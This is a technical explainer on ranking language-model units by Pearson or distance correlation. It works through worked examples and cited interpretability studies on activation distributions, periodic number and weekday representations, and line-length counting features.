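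The table compares this unit with others, again with the concept in half the inputs. "Bell" means a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Activation without the concept | Activation with the concept | r | dCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | +1 or −1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bell | Bell, mean higher by 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Bell | Same mean, standard deviation of 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Bell | Bell, but a random 10% of activations higher by 3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

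A neuron is hard to find, even with distance correlation, if the concept changes only the spread of its activations and not their mean. Doubling the standard deviation gives about the same dCor as moving the mean by half a standard deviation. A shortlist ranked by dCor could easily leave such a neuron out, although its score is above zero.

The unit that moves to +1 or −1 could not be a feed-forward neuron in a Pythia model, because those neurons apply GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. But a neuron that outputs 1 with the concept and either 0 or 2 without it gets the same scores, an r of 0 and a dCor of 0.67, because swapping the two groups changes only the sign of r, and adding a constant to every activation changes neither coefficient. GELU allows this pattern, which could arise if the neuron also responds strongly to some unrelated concept.

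When a unit has only two activations, such as off and on at a fixed strength, dCor equals the absolute value of r. The energy distance is then twice the step size times the squared difference between how often the unit is on with the concept and without it. A sparse autoencoder latent comes close to this case if it is usually zero and fires at a similar strength each time. Distance correlation adds little for such a latent unless its firing strength carries information about the concept.

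### What real activations look like

If a unit's activations form bell curves of equal width with and without the concept, only the means can differ. Both coefficients then detect the same units and rank them almost identically. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* provides evidence that activations are often roughly bell-shaped within a single concept. The study examined components of the hidden state, the vector that passes from one layer to the next, rather than feed-forward neurons. It used Llama-3.2-3B and three smaller models, with datasets labelled by sentiment, emotion or topic.

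For each component of the Llama model and each concept, the study compared the standardised activations with a normal distribution. It counted a component as practically normal if the two cumulative curves were never more than 0.1 apart. On four datasets, at least 99.8% of the components passed, and on the fifth, which has 14 topic categories, 91% did. Average skewness was close to zero. Average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution, ranged from 3.2 to 4.0.

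These checks are fairly lenient. The average skewness could be near zero even if many components were skewed left and many were skewed right. The 0.1 limit also allows a substantial tail. If 5% of a bell curve's activations moved up by three standard deviations, the largest gap would still be only about 0.04. The results support a rough bell shape in the middle of each distribution, but they are weaker evidence about its extremes.

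A bell curve for each concept also doesn't guarantee a bell curve for "everything else", because other concepts in the dataset can occupy bands on both sides of the one being tested. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes a possible example in news articles sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For component 1525, science articles near the middle of their range were about core topics such as microchips, while those near the lower end had elements of world news or sport and those near the upper end, business. This suggests that the science band lies between the others, although the evidence is a handful of selected texts.

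In an idealised version with no spread within each group, science articles would make up a quarter of the inputs and have an activation of 0, with the rest split evenly between −1 and +1. A yes-or-no label for science would have an r of 0 and a dCor of 0.49 with the unit. With real data, the two sides would rarely balance exactly, so Pearson correlation would be weak instead of zero, and might still be too weak to put the unit on a shortlist. In GPT-2, the bands overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6, so units of this type seem more likely in later layers.

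Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how far apart the bands are. Their score is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when a unit has the same activation distribution for every concept and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. They averaged it over all units in a layer. The table gives the results for the hidden state of Gemma-2-2B and for two sparse autoencoders trained on it.

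| Dataset | Hidden state | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.29 to 0.44 for the hidden state and 0.60 to 0.72 for the autoencoder. The distributions for different concepts therefore overlap considerably in an ordinary hidden-state component and less in a typical latent.

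Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single concept. Suppose half of all inputs have the concept, and a latent fires at a constant strength on 1% of those inputs and on no other inputs. It would score 1, but its r and dCor would both be only 0.07, because it doesn't fire on almost all of the inputs that have the concept. In separate experiments on removing concepts from the models, Fereidouni and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs.

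The Jensen–Shannon distance also rises with any difference between distributions, including a difference in means. Neither study counts the units whose means agree while their distributions differ, so we can't tell how often Pearson correlation fails on yes-or-no labels. The bell shapes suggest that it rarely fails when a concept and its opposite each form one band, while the layered bands suggest that it fails more often when a concept is one of many categories.

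### Signals in the extreme tail

A concept can also strongly affect only a few activations. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models that process text and images. They scored each token by how far its hidden state points along a concept vector, the direction that represents the concept. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it. The rest were hard to distinguish from the tokens outside the concept.

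Goldberg and colleagues then tried to detect whether a concept appeared anywhere in an input by checking whether any token exceeded a threshold. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold captured more of these tokens but also too much background noise.

They trace the tail to attention heads, which move information between tokens. In their mathematical model, a head that both reads and writes along the concept's direction multiplies the gaps between token scores. When the distribution is already skewed upwards, the gaps near the top grow fastest.

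The energy distance detects a tail signal only weakly. Suppose a share s of the activations with the concept comes from a shifted distribution, while the rest match the activations without the concept. The gap between the cumulative curves is then s times what it would be if they had all shifted, so the energy distance is s² times as large. The squared difference in means shrinks by the same factor, so with s = 0.1 both numerators fall to 1% of their full size. In the last row of the earlier table, where a tenth of the activations move up by three standard deviations, r is 0.13 and dCor is 0.12. Distance correlation has no advantage here because a tail on one side also moves the mean.

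Changing the activations before scoring them helps more. In the same example, we could record only whether each activation exceeds the 98th percentile of the activations without the concept. About 10% of the activations with the concept would exceed it, compared with 2% of the others, and r would rise to 0.17. The choice of distance can also matter. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) showed that the energy distance belongs to a larger family, and that other members can give more powerful tests.

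For concepts that belong to whole passages or images, the researcher can also change how the token values are combined. Goldberg and colleagues compared detection using the highest token score in an input with detection using the average over all its tokens. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found and equals 1 for perfect detection. On three text datasets, F1 was 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 with the highest token score, compared with 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28 with the average. A table of units built from passage averages could therefore lose much of a tail signal before the screen begins. But for directions taken from sparse autoencoders, detection was about equally good across a wide range of tail sizes. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that training these autoencoders to be sparse already removes much of the background.

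### How well mean differences rank units

The simplest linear screen ranks units by the difference in means. Its only difference from a Pearson screen is that it doesn't divide by each unit's standard deviation, so it favours units with a large overall scale. Subtracting the mean of the other inputs is essential because many units are highly active whatever the input. When Fereidouni and colleagues instead took the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech, the four lists had an overlap of about 38% in Gemma's hidden state.

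In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared several neuron rankings for sparse probing, which trains classifiers on only a few neurons. For each ranking, they trained logistic regression probes on the highest-ranked neurons in seven Pythia models. The table shows F1 scores on new data at the best layer in each case, averaged over models and concepts.

| Ranking method | One neuron | Eight neurons | Runtime in seconds |
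|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a probe on all candidates | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The F-statistic compares the variation between the two groups with the variation within them. For a yes-or-no label and n inputs, it equals (n − 2)r²/(1 − r²), so it ranks neurons in the same order as |r|. The F-statistic screen in the table is therefore equivalent to a Pearson screen. It matched mutual information, which can detect any kind of dependence, and took about a hundredth of the time. The slower methods did better only when they chose several neurons, probably because they can avoid picking neurons that carry the same information.

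This is good evidence that linear screens find useful neurons, but weak evidence that they find all of them. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means in each layer before scoring any with mutual information. In the largest model, this removed 15,360 of the 16,384 neurons in each layer. The final test was also linear. A logistic regression probe on one neuron places a single threshold on its activation, so it could not separate the two cases for a neuron that outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 or 2 when it is absent, even if that neuron had ranked first by mutual information.

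Mean differences also worked well in later comparisons, but the best method depended on the concepts and the number of units. In Gurnee and colleagues' data, the difference in means was better for one or two neurons, and the weights of a full probe were better for three or more. When *From Isolation to Entanglement* repeated the comparison with concepts that tend to occur together, probe weights were instead better for small sets, and the difference in means generally became better somewhere between five and ten units. This may be because the difference in means also gives high scores to units that track the accompanying concept, while a probe can partly separate the two.

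*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for ranking hidden-state components in BERT and two related models, each with 12 layers of 768 components. The concepts were grammatical and semantic categories, with balanced positive and negative examples. Because nobody knows which components are right, the researchers measured how much each method's top choices agreed with those of the others. For parts of speech, the difference in means had the highest agreement in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer they reported. Up to 66% of its top choices matched those of a regularised linear classifier, which works very differently.

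They also trained classifiers on the selected components, but this test distinguished the methods poorly. With 100 components of BERT, accuracy was 96% when the components were selected by difference in means and 92% when they were selected at random. With 30 components, the accuracies were 92% and 81%.

High agreement is weaker evidence for a linear screen than it appears, because three of the other five methods rank components by the weights of linear classifiers. A fourth gives higher scores for activations above a threshold. The fifth, which agreed least with the rest, fits a normal distribution to the activations and can use differences in spread if each class has its own distribution. Fan and colleagues suspect that its ranking is unreliable, citing earlier work that found the method memorised its training task. But they acknowledge that their measure would give a low score to any method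 that found entirely different components. A distribution-based screen could therefore score low because it found units that linear methods miss.

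## Numbers and weekdays: units that respond periodically

When a label is numerical, a unit's activation can rise and fall many times as the label increases, which is impossible with a yes-or-no label. Language models have many units that respond to numbers this way. Pearson correlation and distance correlation both score these units close to zero if the label is the number itself, but a better choice of label makes them easy to find. Weekdays cause a milder version of this problem because the week repeats and has no natural first day.

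### Periodic units in models that add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. They also recorded GPT-J's hidden state after the first layer for each number from 0 to 360 and used a Fourier transform to split these states into waves. The strongest high-frequency waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, the hidden state's position along its direction of greatest variation also rose almost linearly with the number.

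They described this structure as a generalised helix, which combines one straight-line term with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Using the real hidden state for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using the prediction of a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09.

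Kantamneni and Tegmark then found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly, with every other neuron held at its average value. They fitted each of these neurons' preactivations, the values before the nonlinear function, with three linear terms and twelve cosine waves. The waves had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in the first number, the second number and their sum. When they replaced the real values with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The fits were better for the more influential neurons. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, whose neurons multiply two signals together and may support other methods of addition.

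Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the neurons as a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of matching answers. They studied the same GPT-J and Pythia models, plus two Llama3 models, with operands up to 300 and all four arithmetic operations. For each operation in Llama3-8B, they compared the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers with a list of patterns. Some patterns were periodic, such as "the first number is even" or "the result ends in 2", while others covered a range of values. A neuron matched a pattern if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most fit the pattern, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one pattern.

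That threshold is strict for some patterns and lenient for others. A randomly chosen half of the prompts would overlap with "the first number is even" by about 50%, but a random tenth would overlap with "the first number ends in 8" by only 10%. Ablation gives better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one pattern to zero, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. They also found some very clear cases in the first layer, including neuron 8969, which activates for numbers that end in 8.

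A layer can have a periodic component without any unit tracking it closely. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared several kinds of language model and found similar Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. An LSTM, an older design, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer, but its last-digit groups were about a hundred times less separable. The periodic signal was present on average, but much larger variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured it. A screen has to find units whose periodic part is large compared with their other variation.

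### One unit, ten repeats

Suppose a unit's activation is cos(2πa/10) for each whole number a from 0 to 99. It peaks at multiples of 10 and is lowest halfway between them. The number determines the activation completely, but their Pearson correlation r is only about −0.02, since their covariance is −0.5 and their standard deviations are 28.9 and 0.71. Shifting the wave sideways changes r, but |r| never exceeds 0.08.

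Distance correlation does only slightly better than Pearson correlation. The unit's distance correlation is about 0.55 on the numbers 0 to 9, which cover a single period, but about 0.056 on 0 to 99.

We can derive this drop from the distances. Write each number as a = 10i + u, where i is the tens digit and u is the last digit. The activation depends only on u, so what matters is the average distance between two numbers with given last digits u and u′. In nine out of ten pairs, the tens digits differ. The gap between the last digits then adds to the distance as often as it subtracts from it, and has no effect on average. In the remaining tenth of pairs, the tens digits match and the distance is |u − u′|. The average distance is therefore

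33 + |u − u′|/10

Double centring removes the constant 33, so the squared distance covariance is a tenth of its value for a single period. In general, with m periods it is 1/m of the single-period value. The label also has a range m times as wide, which makes its term in the denominator of dCor² about m times as large. Together these changes divide dCor² by about m², so

dCor over m periods ≈ (dCor over one period) / m

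The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the cosine, so the rule holds for any response that repeats exactly. It also holds for Pearson correlation, which loses sensitivity to fast oscillation at the same rate as distance correlation. The tens digit is unrelated to the activation, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but the label's standard deviation grows with m.

The table applies this to waves over the numbers 0 to 99, using the periods that researchers have found in language models. Each wave peaks at 0, except in the column that gives the largest |r| that any sideways shift can produce.

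| Period | Repeats | r | Largest \|r\| | dCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 5 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 50 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.022 |

The dCor values for the shortest periods are slightly higher than 0.50 divided by the number of repeats, because a wave with only a few points per period is not a smooth cosine. Distance correlation has a clear advantage over Pearson correlation for a slow wave that is symmetric about the middle of the range, but little advantage for a wave that repeats every ten numbers or faster.

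A dCor of 0.056 is also below what chance produces in a sample of this size. If we shuffle the 100 activations among the numbers, the average squared dCor is 0.022, about seven times the unit's value of 0.0031. The bias-corrected statistic C, which averages zero for unrelated variables, is about −0.02 for this unit. A screen on these 100 inputs would rank it below most units unrelated to numbers.

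Distance correlation is still guaranteed to detect every kind of dependence given enough data, but it needs more data here. Shen and colleagues' fast test rejects independence at the 5% level when n times C exceeds about 2.84. For numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99, C would average about 0.0031, so a single test would need about 900 inputs for an even chance of detecting this noise-free unit. Screening many units at once requires a stricter threshold and therefore more inputs. Detection is also harder over a wider range of numbers. From 0 to 999, the wave repeats 100 times, and the same test would need about 92,000 inputs.

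### Labelling by last digit

Replacing the number with its last digit, 0 to 9, restores the unit's dCor to 0.55 and changes r to −0.25. Two other ways of coding the digit avoid treating 9 and 0 as far apart. One places the ten digits evenly around a circle and measures the straight-line distance between them. The other treats each digit as a separate category, so any two different digits are equally far apart. The table shows the dCor of three noise-free waves under each label.

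| Label | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, 0 to 99 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Last digit as a number | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Last digit on a circle | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Last digit as a category | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The circle is best for a unit that goes through one cycle every ten numbers, because the label then has the same shape as the response. Categories are safer when the period is unknown, because all three waves get similar scores with them. They also suit a unit that responds to a single digit, as the neuron for numbers ending in 8 roughly does. An idealised version of that neuron, which outputs 1 for those numbers and 0 for all others, has an r of only 0.04 and a dCor of 0.05 with the numbers 0 to 99. Its dCor is 0.58 with the digit as a category, and both coefficients equal 1 with the yes-or-no label "ends in 8".

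*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) ranked the neurons of LLaMA 3 8B by Fisher score, a relative of the F-statistic, using the units, tens and hundreds digits as separate labels. It then inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in each of layers 15 to 24. Many had clear patterns, such as responding to particular digits of an operand or the result. The inspection was small and qualitative, so it supports using digits as labels but doesn't show how many neurons the screen missed.

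The Fisher score uses only the average activation for each digit, and some periodic units, such as a wave with period 20, have the same average for every digit. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, recovered this period, among others, from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The wave is +1 for the numbers 0, 20 and 40 and −1 for 10, 30 and 50, so its average over all numbers ending in 0 is zero. The same cancellation happens for every other digit, but the spread differs between digits. For numbers ending in 5, for example, the activation is always 0. Distance correlation detects this difference in spread and gives the unit a dCor of 0.32 with the digit as a category.

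Screening against the last digit can also miss units. A unit whose activation rises steadily as the number goes from 0 to 99 has an r of 1 with the number but only 0.10 with its last digit. Models use both steady and periodic components, so it makes sense to screen against both the number and its last digit.

For arithmetic, the researcher must also decide which number the label describes. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the influential neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly follow the two operands, while those in later layers mainly follow the sum. If the second operand is chosen at random, with every last digit equally likely, the last digit of the first operand is independent of the last digit of the sum. A neuron that follows only the last digit of the first operand would have a true score of zero against the last digit of the sum, whichever coefficient is used and however the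 digits are coded.

### The weekday ring

The best-known periodic representation of a word concept is the weekday circle, which Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in 2024. The days lie around the circle in calendar order. In further experiments, they used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29.

Engels and colleagues located the circle with a circular probe, which predicts cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7) for day d from the five directions with the most variation. They then moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains most of the information about the day that the model uses in this task. In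 Mistral, adding "very early on" before a day shifted the representation towards the previous day, and adding "very late on" shifted it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle might represent time continuously.

In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged that interpretation in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. They averaged the hidden states for each weekday, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the hidden state along it in equal steps near the start of the model. The output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. The later layers were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The effect was much clearer along the curve than for movement in all directions taken together, where the ratios were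 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, respectively.

They also looked for a concept that might fill the gaps. Clock times shifted the weekday representations in Llama-3.1-8B by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a different direction, derived from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved the representation towards the centre of the ring, not along the arc between the days.

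Together, these results are strong evidence that the ring does not encode time of day in Llama-3.1-8B, and somewhat weaker evidence for seven discrete states. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand why some regions of a model are less sensitive than others, and that the output scores for the weekday names account for a substantial part of the pattern. There are also only seven weekdays, so a continuous concept such as colour might give a different result.

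Both sides agree that the seven days form a circle in calendar order. They disagree about the space between the days, where a screen with weekday labels has no data. But the finding of discrete states removes one reason to prefer a continuous label, which makes categories a more natural choice.

Gupta and colleagues' analysis of ordinary web text is more directly useful for screening. In the plane of the ring, hidden states for the same weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. The researchers substituted each weekday into the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the spread to 0.23. If the spread is equal in all directions, this would raise the correlation between a direction in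 the plane and its best-fitting wave from about 0.84 to 0.97. Context may not affect unit activations in the same way, but a screen could use the same matched passages.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" by first adding the two values as ordinary numbers and only later converting the sum to a day. At the end of the prompt, the addition takes place around layer 18, but a circular representation of the answer does not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, used in addition for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers. Different groups of these neurons respond periodically to the sum, with periods including 2, 5 and 10. The right label for these neurons is therefore the sum before conversion, even when the prompt is about weekdays.

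### Coding the days

The simplest label numbers the days from 0 to 6. Suppose Monday is 0 and a unit's activation is a cosine around the circle that peaks on one of the days. If it peaks on Tuesday, it has an r of −0.79 with the label. If it peaks on Thursday, the middle of the list, it rises and falls by equal amounts and r is exactly 0. If we start the week on Sunday instead, Thursday's number changes from 3 to 4 and the same unit has an r of 0.64. In general,

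|r| = 0.81 · |sin(2πp/7 + π/7)|

where p is the position of the peak, which can lie between two days. If units' peaks were spread evenly around the circle, about 16% of the units would have an |r| below 0.2. Which units a Pearson screen loses would depend entirely on the day the researcher chose to count from.

Distance correlation also depends on which day is coded as 0, though less than Pearson correlation does. With Monday as 0, its value ranges from 0.51 for a unit that peaks on Thursday to 0.87 for one that peaks on Tuesday or Saturday. All of these units follow the weekday equally well, so the differences come only from the coding.

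Placing the days on a circle removes the need to choose a first day. For Pearson correlation, we correlate the unit separately with cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), then combine the two correlations, r₁ and r₂, as R = √(r₁² + r₂²). If all seven days are equally common, a cosine unit has an R of 1 wherever it peaks. For distance correlation, we use the day's two coordinates on the circle as the label, and any such unit that peaks exactly on one of the seven days has a dCor of 0.84.

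The third option is to give each day its own category. The counterpart of Pearson correlation is then the correlation ratio η, the square root of the share of the unit's variance that lies between the seven daily averages. It ranks units in the same order as the F-statistic. For distance correlation, this is the K-sample form, which Shen and colleagues compute by replacing each label with a list of K zeros and ones that has a single 1 in the position of its category. Any two different labels are then equally far apart. With K equally common categories at distance 1 from each other, the squared distance covariance is

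dCov² = (average distance between all activations − average distance within a category) / K

The table compares the three codings for two kinds of noise-free unit, with the days equally common and Monday as 0. The one-day unit outputs 1 on one weekday and 0 on the others. The linear score is |r| for the first row, R for the second and η for the third. Where a score depends on the unit's preferred day, the table gives a range.

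| Label | Cosine unit, linear | Cosine unit, dCor | One-day unit, linear | One-day unit, dCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0–0.79 | 0.51–0.87 | 0–0.61 | 0.35–0.64 |
| Circle | 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Category | 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.64 |

For noise-free units like these, treating the weekdays as categories improves the screening more than replacing Pearson correlation with distance correlation. The linear score then finds both kinds of unit perfectly. Distance correlation cannot reach 1 with categories, because the seven categories are equally distant from each other and a single unit's activations, which lie on a line, cannot match those distances. It is still useful when the days differ in the spread of a unit's activations but not in their average.

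More flexible linear scores are also higher by chance. If we shuffle the labels, the average of η² is (K − 1)/(n − 1), compared with 2/(n − 1) for R² and 1/(n − 1) for r². With the 49 weekday prompts that Engels and colleagues used, an unrelated unit would have an average η² of 0.125, equivalent to an η of about 0.35. This doesn't change how units rank within one screen, but a cut-off chosen for r is too low for η. The statistic C needs less adjustment. Shen and colleagues show that for large samples of unrelated variables, n times C has an average of 0 and a variance of 2, whatever distance the researcher uses.

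To guarantee that only independent variables have a distance correlation of zero, Shen and colleagues require a distance of "strong negative type", a mathematical condition. Ordinary straight-line distance satisfies it, but the number of steps around a circle may not. Suppose the ten last digits are arranged in a ring, and the distance between two digits is the smaller number of steps between them, so that 9 and 0 are one step apart. A unit with period 5 has the same activation for opposite digits, such as 2 and 7. The distances from any digit to 2 and to 7 add up to five. The average label distance is therefore the same for every pair of activations, and the distance correlation is exactly zero, even though the last digit determines the activation. With straight-line distances across the same circle, the distance correlation is 0.40.

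## Character counts: units that respond to a middle range

Some units respond only to one range of a numerical scale, such as character counts from 35 to 55. The best-documented examples come from research on how a language model tracks the length of a line of text. Pearson correlation gives such a unit a fairly high score if its range is at either end of the scale, but zero if it is in the middle.

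### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line will break. Its input is only a sequence of token numbers, which don't encode the length of each word, so it must count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

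In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

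They then examined the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once. They averaged each latent's activation at each character count. For ten latents, this average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each of the ten was active over a limited range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and two were active together for most counts. The ranges were wider for higher counts.

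Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the model's hidden state after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. The ten latents lie along the curve, and blending neighbouring latents reproduces it closely. The curve keeps 150 counts distinguishable, which a straight line could do only if it were very long. It also lets certain attention heads compare the current count with the line width. These heads rotate the count curve onto a similar curve for the width, with a small offset, so that the two match best when the line is almost full.

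Two interventions support this account. When the researchers set the hidden state's components in these directions to zero, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced its hidden state with the average state for other counts. Replacing only the components in the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve, but the researchers didn't test the ten latents one by one in these interventions.

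A linear probe on the hidden state after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that any unit rises steadily with the count, because units that each respond to a limited range can produce the same result. If ten on/off units each covered a tenth of an evenly spread count, weighting each one by the midpoint of its range would give an R² of 0.99.

### Learned features and single neurons

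The ten units in Claude 3.5 Haiku are learned features, not neurons. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that attention heads affected the count representation four times as much as the feed-forward layers did, so they left those layers out of their analysis of how the model counts. Their results therefore don't show whether any single neuron responds to a middle range of character counts.

Replications in open models have also studied learned features and directions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks correctly, while no GPT-2 model exceeded 19.7%. T-Tech then ranked sparse autoencoder latents by how much their average activation varied along the line, which can detect latents that rise and then fall as well as those that only rise or only fall. The top 20 latents in each of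 three models peaked at positions across almost the entire line. One of the highest-ranked latents peaked near 62 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, and another near 69 in Gemma-2-9B. Both peaks are close to the middle of the line, and Pearson correlation is weakest for latents that peak there.

There is also some causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained the model to bring its internal representation of the character count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. However, copying the improved representation into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something else too.

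Other quantities have similar latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved representations of age, temperature and other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. They report that autoencoders often cover such curves with latents that each respond to a small region. Some regions are split more finely than necessary, and others are covered by several redundant latents.

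For single neurons, the clearest evidence comes from arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues examined a Llama3-8B neuron that is most active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and that raises the scores of answers in that range. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a neuron in LLaMA 3 8B that responds to results from 900 to 999. That neuron could equally be detecting a hundreds digit of 9, since both descriptions cover the same three-digit results.

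### A unit that is on for a tenth of the scale

Suppose the count is spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and a unit outputs 1 over a tenth of that scale and 0 elsewhere. The formulas for yes-or-no labels apply with the unit and the label exchanged. In r² = pq(μ₁ − μ₀)² / σ², p = 0.1 is then the share of inputs with the unit on, q = 0.9, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average counts with the unit on and off, and σ² = 1/12 is the variance of the count. If the unit covers the middle, from 0.45 to 0.55, both averages are 0.5 and r = 0. If it covers the top, from 0.9 to 1, the averages are 0.95 and 0.45, so r² = 0.09 × 0.25 × 12 = 0.27 and r is about 0.52.

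In dCor² = pq(2A − B − C) / dVar, A, B and C are now average distances between character counts. A is the average distance between a count with the unit on and a count with it off, B is the average between two counts with it on, and C is the average between two counts with it off. *The Distance Standard Deviation* (Edelmann, Richards and Vogel, 2017) gives 2/45 as the squared distance variance of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, so dVar is √(2/45), or about 0.211.

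| Range | A | B | C | 2A − B − C | dCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tenth | 0.275 | 0.033 | 0.350 | 0.167 | 0.27 |
| Top tenth | 0.500 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.53 |

The middle unit has a positive distance correlation because the counts with the unit off are much more spread out than those with it on, even though their averages are equal. For an on/off unit anywhere on the scale, the algebra reduces to

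dCor² ≈ 0.79(pq + r²)

The pq term depends only on the width of the range, while the r² term also depends on its position. Distance correlation is therefore also higher for units that respond at the ends of the scale, but a unit that responds in the middle always gets half the score of one with an equally wide range at the end.

### What a Pearson shortlist leaves out

Now suppose that ten such units cover the whole scale between them.

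| Part of the scale covered | \|r\| | dCor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% or 90–100% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 10–20% or 80–90% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 20–30% or 70–80% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 40–50% or 50–60% | 0.06 | 0.27 |

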